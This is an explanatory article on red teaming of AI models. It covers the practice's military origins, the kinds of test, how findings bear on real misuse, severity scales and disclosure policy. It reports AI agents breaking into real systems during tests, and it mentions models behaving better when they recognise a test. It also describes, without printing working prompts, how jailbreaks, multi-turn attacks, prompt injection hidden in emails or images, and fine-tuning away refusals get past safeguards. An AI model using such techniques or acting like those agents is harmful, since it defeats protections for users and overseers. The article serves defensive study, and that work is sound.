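# Red teaming of AI models: whether failures found under attack predict real-world misuse

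## What red teaming is and what it is asked to show

Red teaming is organised testing in which people or programs play the adversary to find ways a system can fail or be abused before a real adversary does. Soldiers and computer-security specialists practised it for decades before AI companies took it up. Those companies now attack their own models before release, or bring in outsiders to do it, and publish some of the results. Most of the models are large language models, programs that produce text in reply to a written request (a prompt). Much of the worry behind the testing is about misuse, which means a person using a model with intent to harm, as distinct from the model making an error on its own. Red teaming now covers several kinds of test, and how much a failure reveals about real-world misuse depends on the kind of test that provoked it.

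### From war games to computer networks

The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for the group that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, with a "blue team" standing for the United States. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea further back, to warfare and religion. The Catholic Church, for instance, used to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against making someone a saint. Giving someone the job of playing the enemy can help to correct "mirror-imaging", which a University at Albany glossary (2019) defines as an analyst's assumption that an adversary shares the analyst's own goals and way of deciding. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* also counted devil's advocates as red teams, so the term was already loose before it was applied to AI.

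Security specialists borrowed the vocabulary for exercises in which one side breaks into a building or network and the other defends it. The best-known case is Eligible Receiver 97, a US Defense Department exercise of June 1997. According to *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (Kaplan, 2016), 25 officials of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, played North Korean and Iranian hackers who wanted Washington to lift sanctions. They had the defense secretary's written consent and three and a half months to scout the networks, and almost nobody on the receiving end knew about the exercise. The only restriction, imposed by lawyers, was that the team use commercially available equipment and software and none of the agency's secret tools. This made the team's success more worrying, because other skilled attackers could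 buy the same things.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a set of briefing slides, separates a simulated attack on power and telephone systems from actual intrusions into Defense Department computers. Organisers had set aside two weeks for the intrusions, but the team needed only four days. On the first day it got into the National Military Command Center, which would transmit a president's orders in wartime. Many computers had no password, and others had one like "12345". The team had the most trouble with the server of the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate, until a member telephoned the office, claimed to be from the IT department, and was given the password. According to Kaplan, the only person in the department who responded effectively was a Marine technical officer who noticed something odd and took his server offline.

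Accounts differ on how much of the network the team penetrated. Kaplan writes that it penetrated all of it, whereas *Bracing for guerrilla warfare in cyberspace*, a press account, reports full administrative access in 36 of the department's 40,000 networks, or less than 0.1%. Both accounts could describe the same attack if the team targeted the networks that mattered. Neither shows the most the team could have done, since its chief targeting officer estimated that it used about 30% of its capability (quoted in Martelle 2018, *Eligible Receiver 97*).

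Eight months later, in February 1998, intruders used a well-known operating system flaw to break into at least 11 Defense Department systems. Investigators code-named the break-ins Solar Sunrise. The Joint Chiefs' slides conclude that the attack confirmed the exercise's findings that the department had no effective warning system, too little intrusion detection, unsettled legal questions, and great difficulty identifying attackers. The red team had been right about the weaknesses and the poor response, but the scenario did not predict the attacker. The planners had imagined hostile states, and investigators of the real attack suspected Iraq. According to the National Security Archive (2023), a research institute in Washington, the culprits were two teenagers in California guided by a third in Israel. This is one case, and the officials who declared the findings confirmed were grading their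 own exercise. Still, it shows that finding a system's weaknesses does not always reveal who will exploit them, which is also true of AI.

The changes that followed were mostly organisational. After the exercise, the deputy defense secretary asked a room of generals and colonels who was in charge of fixing the problem, and no one was. In December 1998 the department set up a joint task force for computer network defence, which its commander said had grown out of the exercise (Route Fifty, *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic*, 1999). The department also sped up plans for a scale of network alert levels. U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History* traces the command's origins from 2010 back through that task force. Some specialists doubt that the change went deep. Herb Lin of Stanford University told Sobczak (2015), in *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years*, that attention to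 the subject had risen and fallen with the latest news story.

### How the term came to AI

AI developers took the term "red teaming" from computer security and use it more loosely. *AI Red-Teaming is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, by Friedler, Singh and colleagues, describes a method in which people interact with a system to try to make it produce undesired outcomes, without necessarily breaking into it. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a public red-teaming competition at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. Contestants tried, for example, to get a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem or to reveal a fake credit card number.

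Two months later the term entered US policy, when President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023 defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It described this testing as often done in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers, and most often by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. The flaws it listed were harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse. The order also directed developers of high-risk models to disclose their red-team results and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines (Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli, 2024, *Red Teaming AI*). President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Its definition is still relevant because it covers very different problems. A well-meaning user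 can receive a discriminatory answer, but misuse requires someone with a bad purpose, so a test for one may reveal little about the other.

*What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* (2023), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, questions whether prompting a model until it produces something bad should count as red teaming. In security work, a red teamer emulates an actual attack, and some experts CSET cites consider prompting closer to stress-testing software. A focus on prompts also leaves out theft of the model, tampering with its training data, and every AI system that does not take written language as input. The objection is weaker when prompting is all a real attacker could do, as is true of most people with an ordinary account. For predicting real-world misuse, it seems to matter more whether the testers work from a threat model, which states who the attacker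 is, what they want, and what access, skill and resources they have. Eligible Receiver had one that included details such as the sanctions and the shop-bought equipment, whereas a contestant who gets a chatbot to give a wrong sum is not imitating any particular attacker.

Feffer and colleagues examined six publicly reported exercises and 104 research papers to learn how much the practice varies. The six exercises more often had broad aims, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour, than specific threat models. Some teams were hand-picked experts, some were crowdworkers or conference visitors, and some were language models that generated the attacks. In two cases the testing ran for six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task and tended to return to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce. Some of the papers assumed an attacker who can only type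 prompts, and others assumed one who can corrupt the training process. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, compared with 19 on harms that the researchers consider beyond dispute, such as leaking private information.

All six exercises found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that red teaming is valuable, but that offering it as the answer to every regulatory concern verges on "security theater". The six cases are weak evidence about the whole industry because they are few, nearly all come from what companies chose to disclose, and the models are now old. Later work suggests that the field is still disorganised. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* describes a workshop whose participants generally agreed that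 AI red teaming involves adversarial methods and that no best practices existed. At DEF CON in 2026, Ji and Shea-Blymyer's *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports* still listed inconsistent testing and reporting among the field's problems.

### Other ways of testing a model

A fixed benchmark is a list of questions that testers put to every model in the same way and score by the same rule. It allows comparison between models, which red teaming mostly does not, because two teams rarely try the same things with the same effort. But a red team, unlike benchmark testers, constantly adapts its questions to the model's answers, which is how it finds failures that no one thought to put on a list.

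Penetration testing is more closely related to red teaming. The University at Albany's glossary describes it as security testing in which authorised evaluators mimic real attacks to find ways round the security features of an application, system or network. The two overlap, and Eligible Receiver included much of what a penetration tester would do. But red teaming starts from the adversary and can cover matters outside the software, such as whether anyone notices the attack and who has the authority to respond.

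In an uplift trial, researchers give two groups a harmful task or a safe stand-in for one. One group has the model, and the other has only other tools, such as a search engine. The difference in their results is the uplift, meaning how much the model improves a person's chance of completing the task compared with the other tools. Getting forbidden text out of a model doesn't measure uplift. Feffer and colleagues give the example of bomb-making, a common request in AI testing even though related information is available on Wikipedia. If the model answers, the red team has shown that its safeguards are brittle, but not that the answer would help someone build a bomb.

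Monitoring after release means tracking what users do through usage records, abuse reports and investigations of suspicious accounts. It is the only one of these methods that covers real attackers, but it includes only those the company detects, and it begins after they already have access to the model.

### What the testers attack

Red teaming exercises differ in what they test. Some testers want to know what the model can do, so they need its safeguards out of the way. A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful use, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, account checks, and monitoring. Developers sometimes give expert teams a version of the model without safeguards. Other testers want to know whether the safeguards hold, so they attack them with jailbreaks, which are inputs built to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. Others test the whole product, which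 includes the model, its filters, the outside tools and data it can reach, and the staff who deal with abuse. The telephone call that opened the intelligence directorate's server was this last kind of test, because it exploited a person and an office routine.

Suppose a tester gets a model to write a persuasive fraudulent email. If the developer had switched off the model's refusals, the email is evidence of the model's skill but not of how well its protections work. If the refusals were on, then the refusals failed, though the email may be no better than one a fraudster could write unaided. A tester who uses the public product through an ordinary account also learns whether a filter blocks the text or the company closes the account after repeated attempts. Readers cannot tell what a result shows unless the report states which of these setups the team attacked. Feffer and colleagues therefore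 want every exercise to record the model version, the protections in place and the stage of development.

### Four claims a result may support

Developers and regulators can cite red-team results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Critics can cite the same results to oppose a release. Either way, the results have to support one of four claims.

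The easiest claim to establish is that the system can fail. A single finding, meaning a failure that a red team has produced and recorded, is enough if the record is sound.

To claim that a system fails at a certain rate, testers need to count failures over a known set of attempts, because the rate depends on which attacks they chose and how many times they tried. They also need a judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. A narrower measure, the elicitation probability, is the chance that one sampled answer to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour (a model may answer the same query differently each time).

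The claim that the system does not fail also covers attacks that nobody tried. A null result, meaning a test that found no failure of the kind sought, therefore needs separate evidence that the test would have caught the flaw. Testers can get some of this evidence from a positive control, in which they run the same test on a model known to have the flaw and see whether they detect it. They also have to account for evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested, because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it than in use.

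The claim that people will misuse the system requires evidence of who wants to do harm, how much the model would help them, and what users of earlier models did. Researchers can establish a test's predictive validity, which is how well its scores forecast what happens outside the test, only by comparing those scores with what users later did.

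## How an exercise uncovers ways to misuse a model

Most red-teaming exercises follow roughly the same steps. The team chooses an attacker to imitate and decides what access its testers will have. The testers search for failures, someone judges their findings and ranks them by severity, and the developer fixes the system so that the team can attack it again. If the team chooses the wrong attacker or level of access, even an ingenious finding can be useless for predicting misuse, because nobody outside the test would do what the testers did.

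Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe this routine at Microsoft, whose AI red team dates from 2018 and had run more than 80 operations by October 2024. They report on their own work and don't say how many of their findings later appeared in real attacks. But they cover finished products as well as models on their own, which is closer to what an attacker would face.

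### Choosing the attacker and the access

Microsoft's red team first asks what harm a system could do in the place where people will use it, then looks for ways an adversary could cause it. The same language model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patients' records, and the second use is much riskier. For each operation, the team records the system, the person the testers are imitating, the techniques, the weakness they exploit and the impact. In one example, a scammer hides instructions in an email so that an assistant that summarises the inbox will show the victim a malicious link. The weakness is that the assistant can't reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from other text it reads.

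The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends similar scenarios and adds that companies should identify the stages of an attack at which AI help would be necessary or a significant advantage. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) lists questions that make an imagined attacker realistic: what the attacker wants and why, how many such people there are, what computing resources they have, whether they know which model they are attacking, and whether they can keep probing it. A team that skips these questions may still find failures, but it can't say whose behaviour they predict. It may also waste time on unsuitable attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that hiding instructions in an elaborate code makes little sense if the model is too small to read the code.

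Testers can have far better access than any criminal. CyberScoop reports that between May and August 2025 OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, prototypes of its safeguards, models with no safeguards, internal policy guidance and the models it uses for safety monitoring. The institute was looking for ways someone could misuse GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent for biological harm. Access like this lets testers attack each layer of protection separately, which Wang and colleagues recommend because a strong safeguard can hide a weak one. If a model's trained refusals and an outside filter miss the same requests, the developer gains little from having both.

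A finding that depends on privileged access may not apply to the public product, though. When a developer runs the model on its own computers, it can ban a user or patch a weakness halfway through an attack, so Wang and colleagues think a realistic test should limit the attacker's queries. Testers who send unlimited, undisguised requests to a hosted model probably overestimate what an attacker could get away with. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, and a few rounds of training are generally enough to break its refusals. Testers should assume the attacker will do this, and they underestimate the attacker if they only send prompts.

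### Searching for failures

Designers build safeguards against the misuse they can imagine, but because they think about what a product is for, they can miss other uses that a hostile user would look for. Military planners used red teams to correct a similar blind spot. Microsoft's testers found an example of such a gap in a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the testers put the instructions in an image, because its training had covered text better than images.

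Testers who aren't limited to a fixed benchmark can learn from a refusal, then rephrase the request, break it into parts or try a different approach. Cisco, which sells security products, compared attacks made in a single request with attacks made over a conversation. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from 18.1% to 73.4% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's Claude models had the narrowest gaps. The models also ranked differently in the two tests, so a buyer who compared them only on single requests could have chosen the wrong one. Some of the increase may come from the extra turns, each of which gives an attack another chance to succeed, but real attackers have those chances too.

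Experts, crowds or programs can search a model for weaknesses. Experts are best at combining weaknesses. In one Microsoft operation, they used prompts they wrote by hand to discover an application's internal functions and then extract users' private data. But experts are scarce, and two 2022 studies show how researchers first tried to search on a larger scale.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked crowdworkers to converse with Anthropic's models and try to make them say harmful things. They collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types, which differed in their safety measures. Models trained on people's ratings of their answers became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other three types showed no such trend. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, instead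 used a language model to write test questions for a chatbot. A classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) then flagged tens of thousands of offensive replies. The models in both studies are now outdated, but later teams still use both methods. Microsoft's team has built a toolkit called PyRIT that generates attacks, varies them and scores the results, and the team says it can cover many more risks with the toolkit than it could manually.

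Running more attacks does not guarantee more variety. Feffer and colleagues noted that crowdworkers drift towards the easiest harms. A program can also generate a thousand versions of one attack. A poor search leaves a team with a long list of findings but many kinds of attack and harm untested.

A red-teaming exercise that focuses on sophisticated attacks may miss the ones most likely to occur. Many researchers use a model's internal calculations to find inputs that will break it. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that basic techniques often work just as well or better, with fewer resources and without full access to the model. They cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 100 phishing pages that seemed to have fooled an automated detector. The makers of those pages had relied on tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo. Jailbreaks that people write by hand also circulate on online forums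 much more widely than those computed from a model's internals.

### Judging, ranking and repairing

Someone must then decide which outputs are failures. Microsoft's team uses a language model for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech. It relies on specialists for medicine, cybersecurity and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because automated judges are less reliable there. A poor judge may count frightening text as a failure even though it would never work in practice, or miss a dry paragraph that an expert would recognise as dangerous. These errors matter even more once a team starts counting successful attacks.

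Ranking the findings helps the developer decide what to fix first and avoid overlooking a serious finding among trivial ones. Wang and colleagues note that a single set of instructions for a biological weapon may matter more than a hundred minor policy breaches.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a case in which their testers played a hostile user of a service that processes videos with generative AI. The testers examined the software the service relied on and found an outdated component for handling video. An attacker could potentially upload a specially made file to gain higher privileges in the system and make the service reach internal resources that outsiders should not see. The weakness was in ordinary software, so testers who only typed prompts into the model would have missed it. The service's developers updated the component and moved it into an isolated environment with no network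 access, which should limit the damage if someone later finds a flaw in the new version.

A language model is harder to repair. Engineers could see why the video component was unsafe, but often nobody knows why a prompt produced a harmful answer or which other prompts would do the same. If the developer blocks only the recorded prompt, a slightly different one may still work. Microsoft therefore put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair, which it calls "break-fix cycles". Without the second attack, the developer can only assume the repair worked. The team also has to check whether the repair introduced new risks or made the model refuse harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would pass the retest.

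### What one failure proves

One reproducible case in which a model helps with an attack disproves the claim that it won't, no matter how often it refuses otherwise, so a developer can't answer the finding by pointing to a good average score. The tester doesn't need a representative sample or a theory of why the failure happened, so a red team can produce strong evidence with few people and little time.

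Finding one harmful output does not show how often the model fails. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that the tester may not know how likely the same or a similar prompt is to produce it again. The tester's success rate is also a poor measure, because it depends on which attacks the tester tries. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a red team tries one jailbreak that works, stops, and reports a failure rate of 100%. If it had also tried 99 jailbreaks that didn't work, the rate would be 1%, but the model would be just as vulnerable. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) propose following red teaming with field testing, in which evaluators study how people ordinarily use the system, to learn how common a failure is in regular use.

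A successful attack also doesn't show how bad the failure is or whether the output would help anyone. The instructions may be wrong or incomplete, or the same material may be in a public library. Answering those questions takes something like an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work indicating that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. If that is right, nearly every model can fail in nearly every way, and a developer learns nothing new from a finding that shows only that a failure is possible. The developer can still learn how much effort the failure takes to produce. A failure that a beginner can produce in ten minutes is a much stronger reason to expect misuse than one that takes a specialist three months, though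 both are equally good counterexamples. Computer-security specialists apply similar reasoning when they try to make an attack cost more than it would earn. When Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote, most models were still easy to jailbreak, which in their view explains why real adversaries seldom bothered with methods that took more effort. A red team that doesn't report the hours, queries and skill an attack required therefore leaves out some of its best evidence about misuse.

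### Testing for harms that attackers want

A failure that is easy to produce and reproduce may still be of no use to any attacker. Wang and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, a company that sells red teaming, think much published research has this problem. In their view, papers submitted to the main AI conferences keep adding risk categories, data sets and attack methods, while too many test models against abstract social biases or ethical principles. They would rather researchers tested whether plausible attackers can make a particular product do what its makers have undertaken to prevent. Whether an output is a failure depends on the product, since an assistant for novelists may need to write scenes that would be unacceptable from a children's maths tutor.

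Feffer and colleagues' review gives the complaint some support, since most of the papers it covered dealt only with disputed harms. But some users do want to cause disputed harms, such as people who spread hate speech. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge a case for the research they criticise. A test based on a company's own rules may miss risks to society at large, and researchers need a standard from outside the company to test for those. That is a good reason to keep doing such research, but it doesn't show that the results predict misuse.

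In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe a more realistic test from the same company, Scale. They have a commercial interest in the method because Scale tests models for clients that include AI developers and public bodies. Cybersecurity is a difficult subject for a red team because defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. For example, a port scanner, a program that finds open connection points on a network, helps security teams close them and attackers get in through them. Most people who ask a model about cybersecurity are developers, students and defenders, so a team that scored answers by topic would count legitimate help as failure.

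Scale's graders give every conversation two scores. They score the user's request before reading the reply, because a dangerous reply makes the same request look more malicious than a harmless one does. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. For example, a user who receives working code only has to choose a target, while one who receives an explanation must also write the code. The graders judge the whole conversation, since attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces, and they disregard cover stories such as a claim to be a professional tester.

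The two scores together determine the severity, from P0 (critical) to P2 (medium). If a user asks for a check of their own code and the model provides a working scanner, the finding is medium. It is critical if the user has named a target. Scale also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure, so a developer can't get a good result by making the model refuse everything.

In September 2026 Scale tested six models with 1,849 human-written prompts, which covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for winning the model's cooperation. A language model judged the replies and marked a violation when one was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. An open-weight model did worst, with violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. Oathout and colleagues conclude that attackers will turn to a more permissive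 model when one refuses them.

That seems likely, but the scoring scheme is a better answer to the objection than the published percentages, which measure how often a model complies more than how useful its answers are. A model that answers more often may give worse answers, and a yes-or-no mark doesn't show how many violations would rank as critical. The prompts were also single requests. Wang and colleagues want researchers to prioritize longer conversations, and Oathout and colleagues themselves advise testing a model the way attackers use it, as a coding agent that writes and runs programs.

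### What makes a finding credible

Readers can decide whether to believe a finding by asking whether anyone else has reproduced it, who judged it, what the testers compared it with, and where it falls on a stated scale of severity. A 2026 government test meets these criteria unevenly. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring, and GAO published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* in November. The investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a mass-casualty scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. They met some resistance with all four, including refusals and account suspensions, but got past it and obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours.

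The threat model was a strong point because the investigators had a definite purpose and used commercial products without the developers' knowledge, as an attacker would. The result is strong evidence that the safeguards could fail, but GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for a comparison between the chatbots.

Reproducing the results is harder because GAO withheld its prompts and methods, understandably, since publishing an attack can also help people who want to use it. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says that Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses and reported that its model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. But according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To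 Help Plan Terror Attacks*, the company ran this check itself and used a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. At best, the check shows improvement since the test, and it neither confirms nor refutes the original finding. A proper reproduction would take several attempts on the same version with the same protections.

GAO took the results to outside experts, who confirmed that the suggested attacks would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Independent judgment matters because a developer has reasons to play down a finding and a company that sells testing has reasons to exaggerate it. But the experts were judging plans that the investigators had assembled partly from outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI objected that the report did not always separate ChatGPT's contribution from the rest. The plans also contained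 errors, including inaccurate maps and a date on which the supposed event was not taking place.

The test's lack of a baseline is the most serious gap for anyone trying to predict misuse. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends measuring how much risk a model adds beyond the tools an actor already has. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an internet search. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. Without that comparison, the test shows that the chatbots would help with planning, but not that they would help a terrorist more than the tools already available.

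The verdict of "largely viable" is also hard to compare with other findings. Anthropic has published an early draft of a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each step meant to be several times more serious than the last. An assessor scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. If the first score is zero, the assessment stops and the finding counts as informational. Otherwise, the combined score sets a minimum severity, which the assessor may raise but not lower.

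The baseline in this scheme changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Publicity can also raise the score. A technique known only to a trustworthy researcher gets no points for availability but full points once it is public, even if the model has not changed.

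## Attack skill as a means of defence, and its costs

A useful record of a failure includes the steps that produced it, because developers have to reproduce the failure before repairing it. Anyone else who obtains the record can follow the same steps. A vaguer report would do less harm if it leaked, but it would also be less useful to engineers. Whether the knowledge from red teaming helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on who gets it first and what they can do with it.

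Safeguards face the same ambiguity, since a defender's request can look just like an attacker's. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, had this problem in July 2026 after AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) broke into its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large numbers of the intruder's commands. The staff then switched to an open-weight model on their own computers. Hugging Face says this is no argument against safeguards on commercial models, but it advises defenders to have a capable model they can run themselves ready before an incident.

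The agents turned out to belong to OpenAI, which was testing them with their refusals reduced, so in this case the safeguards on commercial models obstructed only the defenders. OpenAI (2026) has since admitted Hugging Face to a trusted access programme, which lets approved defenders use its models' cyber abilities. This helps with the ambiguity because the company checks the person as well as the request, but a defender who applies only after a break-in has already lost time.

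### One way in, many to close

A defender must close every route that matters, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a system has 100 independent routes and its owner has a 99% chance of closing each one. The chance of closing all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so even this careful owner will probably leave at least one open. Nobody can list all the routes into a language model, because people can phrase a request in endless ways.

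The calculation makes the defender's position look worse than it often is. Some routes lead to nothing an attacker wants, and one repair may close many at once. Defenders can also layer barriers. If a model's refusals, an outside filter and account monitoring each miss one attack in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through.

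When an attack takes many steps, some of the asymmetry between attacker and defender reverses, because a single alarm at any step can expose the attack. With a 5% chance of detection at each step, an attacker who needs 20 steps has about a 64% chance of triggering at least one alarm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left more than 17,000 recorded events. The company's automated monitoring flagged the break-in, and its staff used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours, a task that would usually have taken days. By then the intruders had spent a weekend moving through its systems, so the logs limited the damage but did not prevent it.

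Defenders have other advantages that attackers can rarely match. They can test a model months before outsiders have access to it. They know how the system works, so they can trace why a filter let something through. A developer can also retrain a model, remove one of its tools, ban an account or withdraw the model, while an attacker has to work with whatever the developer leaves in place. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted one of the models involved in the July attack, an internal prototype. These advantages help only if someone uses them, and in Eligible Receiver only one officer in the whole department responded effectively.

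### Which side a finding helps

A finding helps defence most when the owner can fix the flaw quickly and the fix also stops related attacks. OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores and distributes software packages, and OpenAI reported it privately to the vendor. Once the vendor fixes a flaw like this, every customer who installs the fix is protected from attacks that use it. Customers who delay installing the fix may be worse off than before, because attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was.

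Flaws found in language models are harder to fix permanently, because attackers can reword a prompt to get around the fix. The same jailbreak may also work on other companies' models, and a private report to one developer doesn't help the others. If the jailbreak becomes public, attackers can try it on all of these models while each developer is still working on its own fix.

Open-weight models are the hardest case because the developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. A published jailbreak adds little for someone who can train the model's refusals away. The greater risk is to businesses that have built products on the model, because an attacker can practise on a private copy, with no query limit or risk of a ban, and then use what works against a company's customer-service assistant. The company may not know that its assistant shares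 a weakness with a model someone else tested.

### Publishing attacks and the tools that make them

One argument for publishing attacks is that other researchers can repeat the tests, which is difficult when testers keep their prompts secret, as GAO did. Other developers can also try the attacks on their own models. Publicity puts pressure on a company to fix a flaw it might otherwise leave alone. Secrecy may protect very little, since so many jailbreaks already circulate online.

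However, publishing an attack lowers the skill needed to use it. Once a working input is online, a beginner can copy what took a specialist months to find, and the effort the red team recorded no longer reflects how hard the attack is. This is a strong reason to withhold working attacks that have no fix, especially where the possible harm is severe. There is much less reason to withhold the fact that a failure exists, the model version, the kind of attack or the effort it took, because these details help readers judge the finding without enabling them to repeat it.

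A report loses some of its value when details are withheld. After its models broke into real systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and held back the others to protect the organisations affected. That is a reasonable way to treat victims, but outsiders have to rely on the company's description of the transcripts they can't read.

Attack-generating tools raise a further problem because they can produce new attacks after a developer has blocked the old ones. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, October 2026) describes an automated red-teaming system in which language models learn from failed attacks. The system succeeded on 63.2% of tasks in simulated business software, compared with 57.3% for an earlier approach, and again did better in a further test on GPT-5.5. Some of the researchers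 work at Capital One, a bank, which shows that such tools also interest companies that plan to give agents access to customers' accounts and need to know how the agents can go wrong.

Keeping the paper private would probably not have made anyone much safer, since the earlier approach already succeeded more than half the time. A developer can also run such a tool thousands of times before release, whereas an attacker has to send each attempt to a hosted service that may notice and ban the account. This advantage depends on developers running the tool and acting on the results. A small firm that rents a model and adds its own data may do neither, and an attacker with the same tool could find its weaknesses first.

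### Private reports, bounties and legal protection

Coordinated disclosure is software security's long-standing compromise between secrecy and immediate publication. The finder reports a flaw privately, gives the owner a deadline to repair it, and then publishes. The deadline gives the owner more reason to fix the flaw, because it won't stay secret forever. This works well for a flaw like the one in Artifactory, where there is one vendor and an identifiable repair. When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the finder has to contact all of them, and a fixed deadline may pass before anyone knows how to repair the underlying weakness.

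In a bug bounty, a company publishes rules on what outsiders may test and pays for reports that qualify. This gives skilled people a lawful way to sell findings that criminals might also want. But testers look for whatever earns a payment, so if the rules cover only jailbreaks, few people will spend weeks looking for a weakness in the account checks. The company also decides what counts as a flaw, and if it pays only those who agree to stay silent, the public may never hear about the failures testers found.

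In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise a related objection, that public red-teaming events usually confine outsiders to testing systems a company has already built. They base this on 26 interviews and their own attendance at three events, and they ask whether the public in these exercises is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". They would prefer to involve the public while a system is still in development, and to examine the organisation that builds it as well as the model's answers. The sample is small, but the objection also applies to bounties for finished products, because by then the company has made most of the important choices.

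Outsiders who test without an invitation risk having the company suspend their accounts or sue them. Under computer-crime laws, whether access is legal often depends on whether the owner authorised it. Even GAO's investigators had accounts suspended, and an independent researcher with only one account might have to stop.

A safe harbour would reduce this risk. It is a promise, made by the company or written into law, not to punish people who test in good faith, stay within stated limits and report what they find. The argument is that the threat of punishment deters honest testers much more than criminals, so without protection a larger share of those who find flaws will never report them.

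A criminal can claim to be a researcher, so protection for testers can depend on conduct instead, such as registering in advance, stopping once the flaw is clear, and not keeping other people's data. The protection only limits what happens to the tester afterwards, so it needn't oblige a model to answer anyone's request. But a company can give up only its own legal claims, so OpenAI can allow a tester to attack OpenAI's systems but not anyone else's.

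Invited testers usually accept conditions on what they publish. Three members of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under terms that allowed Anthropic to veto the review or redact any part. They say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change during the company's check. Even so, readers can't tell from one published review how a company would treat a more damaging one.

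Anthropic has since loosened these terms for METR (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, October 2026). According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, METR may publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR may say publicly that it has removed something.

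Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, still need permission to publish. Caution about biological findings is reasonable because they could help someone cause great harm. But the requirement leaves the company with the most control over results in one of the areas where outsiders most need to know whether its safeguards work.

### Tests that reached real systems

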